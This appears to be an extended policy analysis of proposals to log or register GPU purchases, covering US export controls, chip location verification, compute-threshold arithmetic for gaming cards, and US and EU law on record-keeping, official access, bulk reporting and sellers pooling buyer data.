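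The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) because officials consider the risk of smuggling there unusually high. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States can receive chips in those countries without a licence, but only if the transaction is reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter must report it, or whoever later ships the chips onward or transfers them within the country.

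A shipment of servers to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia would therefore have to be reported to the government, while the same shipment to a Malaysian company would need a licence. Either way, officials learn who is receiving the chips. Of the current US rules, this is the closest to a purchase log for GPUs, but it covers companies abroad rather than customers in American shops.

The other main change concerns rented computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in a third country even if nobody could lawfully ship those chips to China. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips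 will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" has a numerical definition. US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The new control applies above a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. The rule adds together the TPP of sites that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings.

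Unlike a purchase log, this control can still apply after a chip's first sale. If a data center starts serving such a customer a year after buying the chips, the operator needs a licence, even if the chips have changed hands since export. Data centers that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Services that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online retailers and social networks, are exempt.

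Exporters and data centers must also investigate whether anyone in the embargoed countries owns or controls their customers, directly or through other companies. This takes much more than checking a driving licence, because a company registered in Singapore can show genuine papers and still belong to a firm in Shenzhen.

BIS also requires customer checks for some direct sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, allows case-by-case decisions on exports of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The conditions include these checks and a cap on volume.

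### Gaming cards under the export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security has treated gaming cards more lightly since October 2023, when its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 chip controls. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the revision let companies continue exporting chips for consumer applications. But a chip neither designed nor marketed for data centers stayed outside the controls only if its TPP was below 4,800.

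The fastest gaming cards exceed that. The RTX 5090 can perform 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 6,704. For such cards, the 2023 rule created a procedure called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter sending them to China had to notify the government, which decided within 25 days whether the sale could go ahead or needed a full licence, according to the National Law Review. In 2024 BIS split the procedure in two. JD Supra reports that the notification version then applied to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, while a separate exception covered certain other destinations. Nvidia avoided the ceiling by designing slower versions of its top gaming cards for the Chinese market.

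The November 2026 rule does not appear to have changed this treatment. BIS's summary lists four main changes (the control on remote access, the five new countries, tighter rules for chip factories, and the formal end of a Biden-era licensing plan), and none of them is about gaming cards. The rule also removed some licence exceptions, but Morrison Foerster describes them as part of the Biden-era plan, which dates from January 2025. A gaming card fast enough to fall under the controlled product code would still count toward the 12,000,000 limit if someone installed it in a data center. About 1,790 RTX 5090s would reach that limit.

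In its 2023 rule, BIS also addressed the possibility that a buyer who couldn't get one powerful data center chip would combine several weaker ones. It added a second test, based on a chip's performance per square millimeter, that covers small chips with an efficient design. A customer can still buy a large number of slower gaming cards without triggering the test, because it applies to each chip regardless of order size.

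Export controls also assume that officials can check who is using a chip after the sale and notice when it moves through a third country, but the controls don't give officials a way to do either (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). For example, an exporter can honestly report a shipment to Malaysia in March, and the chips can still be in China by June.

### Checking where a chip is

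Nvidia and Congress have both focused on that gap. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs, often called neoclouds, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets a customer confirm the identity (which chip it is, not who bought it) and location of its chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia also said it would keep sending people to customers' sites to check that its products were still there.

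Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs at the time of the announcement, about one in 200 of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, of all makes, that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. The new requirement will raise the number, but it applies to companies that already have a business relationship with Nvidia. A smuggler who buys through a front company and moves the chips to an unannounced site has no reason to install the software. Missing reports could still be useful evidence if Nvidia knows which chips should be sending them and follows up when they don't.

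The Chip Security Act would make location checks mandatory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination.

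The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three main possibilities: inspecting the site, having the company attest to where the chips are, or having the chips respond to a signal.

The signal method works because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be at most 1,000 kilometers away, allowing for the round trip. That can prove that a chip supposed to be in Frankfurt is not in Beijing. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from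 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, assesses how workable and cost-effective such methods are.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the method is possible, but that the company had put nothing in writing. Nvidia's trade association opposes the bill and has questioned whether it is feasible.

The bill's inspection option calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can arrange to have the right number of chips in the building that day. Inspections would need to be random or at very short notice, as they can be in nuclear verification.

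The 2025 version of the bill defined covered chips by export-control codes that include the fastest gaming cards. If the final text keeps that definition, an RTX 5090 shipped abroad could need a security mechanism, unless the department exempts it. Exporting the card triggers the requirement, so a sale in Ohio to an Ohio resident would not.

The Chip Security Act had not become law by mid-November. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On November 13, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version. On November 18, Rehman wrote that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December.

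Even a perfect location check wouldn't reveal who bought a chip or who controls it now. If the owner of a warehouse in Frankfurt sells a hundred GPUs to the tenant next door, the chips will still report the correct city.

### Registries that would follow the owner

Several researchers have proposed registries that would add the missing owner's name. The proposals differ mostly in which handovers they would record and where tracking would end.

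Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) treats the record of chip owners as one of three parts of a system for verifying rules on large training runs. In the first part, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training. In the second, the developer keeps enough information to prove to an inspector how the training produced that snapshot. Both would be useless if a developer could train on chips that nobody knew about, so the third part monitors the supply chain to make sure nobody can gather a large number of untracked chips. The system excludes consumer devices by design, so it would track only specialized AI chips.

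Fist and Grunewald (2023) had a narrower purpose. In a working paper on chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they proposed recording who holds exported AI chips and inspecting a random sample of them. Their registry would cover chips that matter for export control, so it would not record an American gamer's purchase of a graphics card.

Random inspection makes a registry much cheaper to check than its size suggests. If a company has secretly resold a fraction f of its registered chips, and an inspector asks to see n of them at random, the chance that at least one is missing is approximately:

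1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a company has registered 1,000 chips and resold 100 of them. An inspector who asks to see 20 of the registered chips, chosen at random by serial number, has about an 88% chance of finding at least one missing. This check works only if the registry lists every chip the company received and the inspector can enter the building. Both conditions would be hard to meet for cards in private homes.

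Sastry and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on computing power, proposed an international chip registry. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, every chip would have an identifier that is hard to forge, and inspectors would make spot checks. The main difference from a gun dealer's book is that resellers would report too, so the record would continue after the first retail sale. Sastry and colleagues also advise leaving out small-scale computing, so the registry would apply only above a size limit.

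In 2024, the research nonprofit Convergence Analysis examined a domestic version, a registry of who owns high-end AI chips in the United States. A distributor in Texas can sell 500 of these chips to a buyer in Nevada without any report to BIS, although officials can ask a good deal about the same shipment if it is going to Malaysia. A domestic registry would close that gap for data center chips. If it covered only high-end AI chips, ordinary gaming cards would again be excluded.

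The OHGOOD proposal would exempt low-risk transfers from its tracking, so whether a transfer is tracked would depend on the transaction and not just on the chip. The exemption could spare a gamer who sells an old card to a neighbor. But someone would have to decide what counts as low-risk, and a careful smuggler could imitate the easiest signs to use, such as a small quantity or a private buyer.

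*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these elements. It proposes a global registry, a chain of custody for chips (a record of every handover from the factory onward, so that a missing step would be noticeable), identity checks on buyers, and location checks after the sale. The aim is to let governments pause the training of the most powerful models, so the proposal focuses on anyone who could gather enough chips to train one. Ansari notes that proposals of this kind depend partly on technical mechanisms that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. Sellers could, however, start the identity checks without new hardware.

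Scher and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the lowest threshold of the group. Their draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to register any cluster (a set of connected AI chips) with more computing power than 16 H100s. Barnett, at the same institute, writes that the plan would also move these clusters into monitored data centers and have governments track chip production so that new AI chips went only to those centers.

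The threshold of 16 makes sense as a limit on training because 16 H100s running at 40% of their top 8-bit speed would need about two and a half years to perform 10^24 operations. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would have to connect many more chips, and would pass the registration threshold long before reaching the forbidden training size. Shops could still sell a few cards to each customer, since the agreement would not track groups of chips smaller than 16 H100s or their equivalent.

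In August 2026 Barnett went further and suggested that governments restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power instead. Renting would replace most of the small purchases that are hard to track in a registry. Cloud companies would keep the records instead of retailers, and they already track each customer's hardware, hours of use and payment details for billing.

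Renters can split their purchases too, though. Ansari observes that a customer refused by one cloud company can divide the work among several others, and that one company's billing records don't show what the customer is doing elsewhere. Barnett's suggestion also covers AI chips in general, and he leaves open whether gaming cards count. If they do, the policy would end retail sales of a popular consumer product because of a small minority of its buyers. If they don't, small buyers who want their own hardware can build a cluster from gaming cards.

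### How many gaming cards make 16 H100s

A shop can apply a threshold set in H100-equivalents only once it has been converted to a number of cards. Sixteen H100s convert to four different numbers of RTX 5090s, depending on which of Nvidia's specifications is compared. The speeds below exclude a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the figures in Nvidia's advertising.

| Specification | H100 | RTX 5090 | Cards needed to match 16 H100s |
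|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, fastest mode | 1,979 trillion | 838 trillion | 38 |
| 8-bit operations per second, with more precise sums | 1,979 trillion | 419 trillion | 76 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 40 |
| Speed of reading from memory | 3,350 GB per second | 1,792 GB per second | 30 |

The calculation is the same in each row. Sixteen H100s have 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB of memory, and matching that takes 1,280 ÷ 32 = 40 cards. Matching their speed in the fastest mode takes 16 × 1,979 ÷ 838 = 37.8 cards, so the buyer needs 38.

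The two speed figures differ because of how the chips add numbers. A neural network multiplies many pairs of numbers and sums the results. A chip can keep the running total in a short format, which is quick, or in a longer one that loses less to rounding. Developers usually want the longer format for training. The H100 runs at its full rated speed with the longer format, while the RTX 5090 drops to half, so a buyer needs twice as many RTX 5090s to match the H100s as they would with the shorter format.

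Memory matters because a model has to fit into the combined memory of the chips that run it, however fast they are. Matching the H100s takes 40 cards by memory and 38 by top arithmetic speed, but these numbers are close by coincidence and may not stay close in the next generation. If a maker doubled a card's memory without changing its speed, 20 cards would match the H100s' memory, while matching their speed would still take 38.

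None of the four rows includes the speed of the connections between chips. Nvidia links H100s in a server at up to 900 GB per second, about seven times what an RTX 5090 gets through the standard slot in a computer. Training requires the chips to exchange results constantly, so 76 gaming cards would be slower than 16 H100s even though they match on paper. The ratio that Baker and colleagues use gives a fifth answer, about 48.

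A legislator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before choosing a number. If it is meant to catch training, 38 cards is a cautious limit and 76 a more realistic one. If it is meant to catch someone running a dangerous model that has already leaked, memory is the better measure, and neither limit is low enough. Barnett puts the size of the leading open models, which anyone can download, at about 1 terabyte. That would fit on 32 RTX 5090s, with almost no room for the working memory the model also needs. Those 32 cards count as fewer than 14 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed, so their owner would not have to register. Someone who ran the same model on 13 actual H100s would not have to register either.

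The cards for a cluster just under the limit would also be fairly cheap. At the launch price, 37 RTX 5090s cost about $74,000, although buyers have often paid more. A small animation studio or a university department might place such an order.

The 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast connections between the chips. That equals about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. The 12,000,000 limit in the November 2026 rule equals 758 H100s. A customer in an ordinary shop could reach Scher and colleagues' threshold but would not come near either of these.

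Even then, the seller would rarely know when a customer had reached the threshold, because it applies to connected chips and the seller sees only the order. A customer who already owns 30 cards passes the limit by buying eight more. A school that buys 40 cards for 40 separate classroom computers may never have a cluster. To apply a limit on clusters, officials would need to know what chips the buyer already had and how the buyer was using them.

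The right number would also shrink over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, work that takes 16 H100s today would take about 0.6 of an H100 in three years, or two RTX 5090s. To keep covering the same abilities, a registry would by then have to record people who bought a second gaming card.

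## What the law allows governments and sellers to do with buyer records

A GPU purchase log could involve four acts that judges treat separately. A government can order shops to record who bought what. Officials can ask to read one shop's records, or require every shop to report on many customers at once. Competing shops can also combine their records, with or without an official order. American judges have given legislators wide freedom to make businesses keep records and have argued mainly about who may read them. European judges treat the record itself as an interference with privacy, so a log there needs a justification before anyone reads it.

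### Whether any US statute already allows a log

Federal officials would need a statute that lets them require sellers to log domestic GPU sales. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is poorly suited to this because it hardly covers sales inside the country. The Commerce Department can punish a shop that sells chips knowing that the buyer will smuggle them, but requiring every shop to record every customer would be a much broader power. The president's emergency powers over foreign commerce apply to transactions in which a foreign person has an interest, and a shop would have to question all its customers to identify them.

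The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more promising. Congress passed it during the Korean War so that presidents could direct industry toward defense needs. Section 705 (U.S. Code, 2018) lets the president require any person to keep records and submit reports. Officials may use this power only to carry out the Act, including to study whether American industry can support national defense. They must also define the purpose of an inquiry in advance and make sure no other agency already has adequate data.

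President Biden's 2023 executive order used these information powers to make AI companies report on training and safety tests, according to a Lawfare commentary. The order also required anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster, rather than the seller, to report its location and computing power. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that the Act's text and history did not authorize some of the order's provisions. President Trump rescinded the order before the courts settled the question.

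How much section 705 allows probably depends on the kind of log. The Commerce Department has long used it for surveys of industry, so a one-time survey asking distributors which customers hold more than 1,000 data center GPUs would be fairly safe legally. Quarterly reports on large orders would be more doubtful, though the 2023 order is a loose precedent. A permanent log of everyone who buys a gaming card would be hard to justify, because nearly all of those buyers have nothing to do with defense supply. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance.

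The Act is an unreliable basis for anything permanent because Congress renews it for limited periods. According to Lawfare, the latest extension runs through September 2026. The powers in Section 705 last two years longer than the Act, but officials would have little left to administer with them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an August overview of a renewal bill, lists proposed changes to the provisions on collecting information and on penalties. A new statute written for GPUs, like the ones Congress passed for cold medicine and guns, would be more reliable.

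### Ordering shops to keep the record

Such a statute would probably survive a challenge under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The main precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a law that required banks to record their customers' identities and keep copies of many checks. A bankers' association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued, arguing that a bank that copies checks on government orders becomes the government's agent and so "seizes" its customers' papers.

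The justices rejected this by six votes to three. They reasoned that the bank was a party to each transaction and that many banks had kept such records anyway. Officials could also get the records only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena (a formal demand for documents). A shop is likewise a party to the sale of a graphics card, and most shops already keep some record of it.

The Court also found the cost reasonable. Bank of America had spent $392,000 on copying in 1971, about 0.2% of its net income. A small computer shop might have a stronger case than a large bank that the cost is too high. By the time the Court ruled, the Treasury had exempted checks of $100 or less because it had concluded that investigators would lose little. An official estimated that this would exclude 90% of personal checks. A minimum order size for GPUs could likewise exclude most gamers.

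In the EU, a shop that records a named person's purchase must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR lists six grounds on which a business may use personal data, two of which are relevant here.

The first ground is a legal obligation. A shop may keep a log because a law requires it, but that law must serve a public interest and be proportionate to it. The second is a legitimate interest of the shop or someone else. The interest must be real and lawful, and the shop must need the data to pursue it and must not override the customer's rights. A shop that limits scarce graphics cards to one per household could probably keep names for a few weeks on this ground.

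A retailer could not easily rely on legitimate interest to keep a log for the police. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a private company cannot in principle claim law enforcement as its own legitimate interest, because that aim is unrelated to its business. According to the GDPR's preamble, a company may still report a possible crime in an individual case. But a retailer that wanted to record every GPU buyer for this purpose would need a law requiring it to.

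Even with such a law, the GDPR's data minimisation rule limits the record to what its purpose requires. If a document number is enough to identify a buyer, the shop shouldn't keep a photocopy of the passport.

### A log of everyone, or only of large orders

The Court of Justice has twice rejected laws that required records on nearly everybody. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that made phone and internet companies store data about all their users' communications for six months to two years. The judges objected that the directive covered people with no link to serious crime, set no proper limits on official access, and did not tie the storage period to how useful the data were. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court applied similar reasoning to national laws in Sweden and Britain. It still allowed targeted retention, such as keeping data about people in a particular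 area or with some connection to serious crime.

Those rulings do not settle the question for GPUs, because phone records can show whom a person talks to, where and how often, while an entry in a GPU log shows that someone bought a graphics card.

Registration of prepaid SIM cards, a cheap, legal product that millions of people buy to connect their phones to a network, is a closer comparison. In a 2022 case against the Irish police commissioner, the Court again rejected blanket storage of phone records. But it added that, for the purpose of fighting serious crime, EU law does not stop a country from making sellers check and record who buys a prepaid SIM card and give that information to the authorities when needed. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, had accepted a similar German law in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020).

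A government defending a log of all GPU buyers would rely on the SIM cases, but it would have difficulty showing a comparable need. Police often start an investigation with a phone number and want to know whose it is, but they rarely start with a graphics card. The table compares a log of all buyers with one that covers only buyers of ten or more cards, a number chosen only for illustration.

| What a court would ask | Every GPU buyer | Orders of ten or more cards |
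|---|---|---|
| Is the aim important enough? | Possibly, if the law names a serious offence such as large-scale smuggling | Same |
| Who is in the file? | Mostly private people with no link to any offence | Mostly companies, schools and resellers |
| Would a milder rule do nearly as well? | Probably, because a minimum order size would leave out most gamers | It is harder to think of one |
| How long can the shop keep an entry? | Weeks or months would be easier to defend than years | A year or more, if investigations need it |

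The GDPR protects people, not companies, so much of a log of large GPU orders would fall outside it. The name of the employee who collected the GPUs would still be personal data. The EU's explosives rules require records only of business and licensed buyers, kept for 18 months, which shows that European legislators can require a similarly narrow log.

The best argument for recording every buyer is that a log that starts at ten cards would miss people who split a large purchase into smaller ones. But a government would need evidence that buyers do this often enough to justify recording everyone else, and there is currently very little evidence either way.

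### Reading one shop's records

In the United States, a customer usually has no constitutional right to stop officials from reading a shop's records of their purchases. The rule comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976). After a fire in a Georgia warehouse exposed a 7,500-gallon distillery and untaxed whiskey, federal agents served subpoenas on two banks used by the tenant, Mitch Miller. The banks handed over copies of his records without telling him. At his trial, prosecutors used his checks to prove that he had rented a van and bought radio equipment, sheet metal and pipe. These transactions were lawful but helped to show an unlawful plan, and investigators would look for the same kind of evidence in a GPU log.

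In United States v. Miller, the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in his banks' records, because he had voluntarily given the banks the information. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. The Court applied it even though a statute required the banks to keep the records. Congress can give customers more protection than the Constitution does. In 1978 it gave bank customers a right, with exceptions, to be told when federal officials want their records, but no equivalent rule covers customers of electronics shops.

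Sellers also have rights, as *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) established. A Los Angeles ordinance made hotels record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, keep the details for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. Motel owners sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4. It held that an owner must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty.

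The *Patel* ruling left the duty to keep the register in place and places only a light burden on the police. An officer can issue a subpoena by filling in a simple form, without probable cause (good grounds to suspect a violation). A judge or hearing officer reviews the demand only if the owner objects, which the Court expected to be rare. If Congress required a GPU log, it could satisfy *Patel* by adding a sentence that lets shops challenge a demand for records.

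A law on GPU sales records could not simply copy the inspection rules for gun dealers. The Supreme Court recognizes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners must expect inspections without a warrant. The majority in *Patel* counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* (Little) reads the decision as restricting the exception. Electronics retailing has no comparable history of government supervision, and one new record-keeping requirement would not create one. The *Patel* majority thought Los Angeles was wise not to argue that its rule requiring hotels to keep guest registers itself made them closely regulated.

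### What phone-location cases may change

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to one kind of record, the location history held by phone companies. Police investigating robberies had obtained a suspect's location history without a warrant, and the Court held that getting seven days of this data was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal far more about a person than a bank slip does, and that people don't meaningfully choose to share them because modern life requires a phone.

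The Court extended this in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 29, 2026). A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a warrant ordering Google to search its stored location data for phones that had been within 150 meters of the building. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users. Officers narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie. Six justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough.

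The Fourth Amendment still does not require police to get a warrant for purchase records. Justice Alito, dissenting, asked whether they would soon need one for someone's Amazon purchase history, but accepted that such records "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine" for now. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, agrees that *Miller* remains good law but says the doctrine covers less and less as technology changes.

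A GPU sales log required by statute looks much more like the checks in *Miller* than the location history in *Chatrie*. The buyer deals directly with the shop, sees the clerk write down the details, and reveals one purchase. An online shop's order history is a slightly harder case, because the *Chatrie* majority gave weight to the way Google users consult their location history as a personal journal, and some customers use their order history similarly.

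The kind of search may also come to matter. If customs officers find a smuggled card and use its serial number to ask a shop who bought it, the request concerns one sale and yields one name. If an official instead searches a pooled database for everyone in Ohio who bought more than five cards since March, the search begins without a suspect, as it did in *Chatrie*. The Court has not said that a search of purchase records needs a warrant for that reason. But legislators who want their log to last could require a judge's approval for the second kind of search. This would rarely hinder investigators, who would not need such searches often.

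EU law sets stricter conditions for police access when data reveal more about a person's private life. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police had the code number of a stolen phone and wanted to know who had put SIM cards into it. The Court of Justice held that learning a few names and addresses was a limited intrusion, so the police could seek them even for an ordinary crime. Tracing a stolen graphics card by serial number is very similar. When data expose a person's private life in detail, the Court allows access only for serious crimes and with advance approval from a court or independent body. A GPU log alone would rarely be that revealing, though a record of everything someone bought might be.

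### Sending reports to the government in bulk

When shops keep their own logs, officials have to ask a shop each time they want information. If shops must instead send every entry to an agency, officials can search all the entries without asking anyone, but American law less clearly allows this.

*California Bankers* also dealt with a Treasury requirement that banks report cash transactions above $10,000. The Court ruled that this requirement did not violate the banks' rights. It did not decide whether the reports violated the customers' rights, because none of the depositors who sued had claimed to make such a transaction. In 1974, $10,000 was worth more than $65,000 in today's money, enough to buy about 33 RTX 5090s at their launch price.

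Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, agreed with the result but warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". Powell wrote that financial records can reveal a person's activities and beliefs, and that no judge checks a report before an agency receives it. Together with the three dissenters, the two justices would have made a majority against a broader rule. Powell's warning is not binding, but it suggests that a duty to report unusually large GPU orders is legally much safer than a nightly upload of all sales.

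In 2016 the tax authorities demanded records on a huge number of customers from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. A court narrowed the demand to customers who had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 in a year, which still left about 14,000 people. One of them, James Harper, argued that the demand violated the Fourth Amendment. A federal appeals court relied on *Miller* and ruled against him in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. That refusal sets no precedent, and it came a year before *Chatrie*.

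When an agency holds reports about named people, the Privacy Act of 1974 requires it to tell the public that the database exists. The act also limits how the agency shares the contents, but makes a wide exception for "routine uses" that the agency announces. A legislator who wants GPU reports used only against smuggling would therefore have to write that restriction into the GPU law.

In Europe, the nearest comparison is the system for air passengers. An EU directive makes airlines send governments the booking details of everyone who flies into or out of the EU, so that officials can look for terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human-rights group challenged it, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the Court of Justice let the directive stand only by reading it narrowly:

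- Governments may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime connected with air travel.
- They may not keep everyone's data for the full five years. After six months, they need an objective reason to keep a particular passenger's.
- They may collect data on all flights within the EU only while they face a real terrorist threat. Otherwise they must choose particular routes or airports.
- A person must review each automated match before anyone acts on it.

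The judges had reason to insist on human review. According to figures before the Court, at least five out of six people the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

Under these conditions, a central EU database of all GPU buyers would be hard to defend. The government would first have to show that the offence it wanted to stop was serious, and running an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s might not be illegal. It would then have to delete most gamers' entries within months, although a smuggled card could turn up much later. Reports limited to large orders would fit the ruling far better, because the size of an order is an objective reason to look at the buyer.

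### Sellers combining their own records

The cold-medicine database pools pharmacies' records because state laws require pharmacies to use it. Electronics shops that set up a similar database on their own would be doing so without such a law.

In some states, a shop could break the law just by collecting buyers' data. California's Song-Beverly Credit Card Act forbids shops from demanding and recording a customer's address or telephone number as a condition of accepting a credit card. The clerk may ask to see identification but may not write down the details. New Jersey restricts what shops may scan from a driving licence, and Maryland limits companies to data they reasonably need to provide what the customer asked for. These laws make exceptions for records that another statute requires, so a mandatory log could be legal where a voluntary one is not.

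About 20 states also have general privacy laws that apply to larger businesses. California's allows a company to use personal data only for the purpose it stated when collecting the data, or for a compatible one. A customer who gave an address for a warranty would not expect a competing shop to receive it. California also treats exchanging data for anything of value as a sale, and consumers may opt out of sales. Two retailers that swap buyer lists may therefore have to let customers refuse, and smugglers would have the most reason to do so. The law has exemptions for cooperating with the police and preventing illegal acts, but a retailer would be relying on them to cover routine sharing of data about innocent customers.

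Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, but it leaves sellers some room to share information about buyers. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court ruled that sharing facts to prevent fraud was lawful. Cement makers had promised builders a fixed price for all the cement that a particular job needed. Some builders in effect split their buying by signing such contracts with several makers for the same job, then took more cement than they needed when the price rose. The makers' association investigated the jobs and circulated its findings.

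GPU sellers could probably share facts about suspicious orders on the same reasoning. But if they agreed to refuse a listed customer, the customer could sue them for an illegal boycott. It is safer for each seller to see the facts and decide for itself, or for a statute to require the refusal. The shared records should also leave out prices, profit margins and stock levels, which competitors could use to coordinate what they charge. An independent operator could tell a seller that a customer had already bought eight cards without saying where.

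The federal government can offer sellers more protection by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among them under the Defense Production Act, if officials find that national defense requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* notes that Congress has made the Act's antitrust protection for certain agreements of this kind permanent, so it does not depend on the next renewal. Officials used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The agreement protects sellers only from antitrust claims, and state privacy laws would still apply.

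European competition law reaches a similar answer. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the Court of Justice examined a Spanish register in which lenders shared information about borrowers' debts. It held that such a register does not normally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, all lenders can join on equal terms, and the register does not reveal which lender a customer used. A shared register of GPU sales could be designed to meet the last two conditions. Meeting the first would depend on the market, because a few large chains may sell most of the cards in a small country.

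The GDPR is a bigger obstacle to retailers sharing buyer records. Its preamble accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so shops might be able to share data about stolen credit cards. But illegal export does not cost the shop anything, and under the *Meta Platforms* ruling, helping the police does not count as the shop's own interest. The GDPR also lets private companies keep data about criminal offences only where a law authorizes it, which would rule out most shared blacklists of convicted smugglers. European retailers that wanted to pool GPU sales records to fight smuggling would therefore need legislation.

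### Records that expose less

The law can restrict who may search a log, but a later government could change the rules and a thief would ignore them. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend that governments also build privacy protection into the technology. Three fairly simple methods can do this for purchase records, but each leaves some information exposed.

A system can allow searches only by serial number, as ATF's NTC Connect does. This works well against casual snooping, but someone with a list of all the serial numbers, which card makers have, could use a computer to look up each one and rebuild the complete list of buyers. To guard against this, the operator would need to limit the number of searches and have someone outside the agency review them. Serial-number search also doesn't help officials notice a stockpile, because they must have a card before they can search.

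Another method replaces each buyer's identity with a hash, a string of characters calculated from the buyer's licence number. The same number always gives the same hash, so an operator can add up one person's purchases across shops without seeing a name.

A plain hash of a licence number offers almost no protection, because anyone can try all the possible numbers. A California driving licence has one letter and seven digits, which allows

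26 × 10,000,000 = 260,000,000 combinations.

A high-end gaming card can calculate roughly 20 billion simple hashes a second, so it could try them all in about a hundredth of a second and reveal who the buyers were.

The operator can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. Each shop sends the licence number through a device that holds the key, and only the resulting code goes to the central database. With a limit of ten cards, the system might work like this:

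1. A customer buys four cards at shop A. The database stores the code and the number four.
2. The customer buys five more at shop B. The database finds the same code and raises the total to nine.
3. The customer asks for three at shop C. The total would be twelve, so the database alerts the operator.
4. The operator tells the three shops to preserve their own records of these sales. An official who wants the name must get a subpoena or court order.

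Until the third purchase, nobody outside the shops could connect the code with a person unless they had the key. The key is the weak point because whoever holds it can test licence numbers as easily as before, and a court could order them to do so. If the key were split between two organizations, both would have to cooperate or be hacked before anyone could use it. The system also counts a customer who shows a passport once and a driving licence another time as two people, unless every customer must use the same type of document. It can't detect straw purchases any better than an ordinary database.

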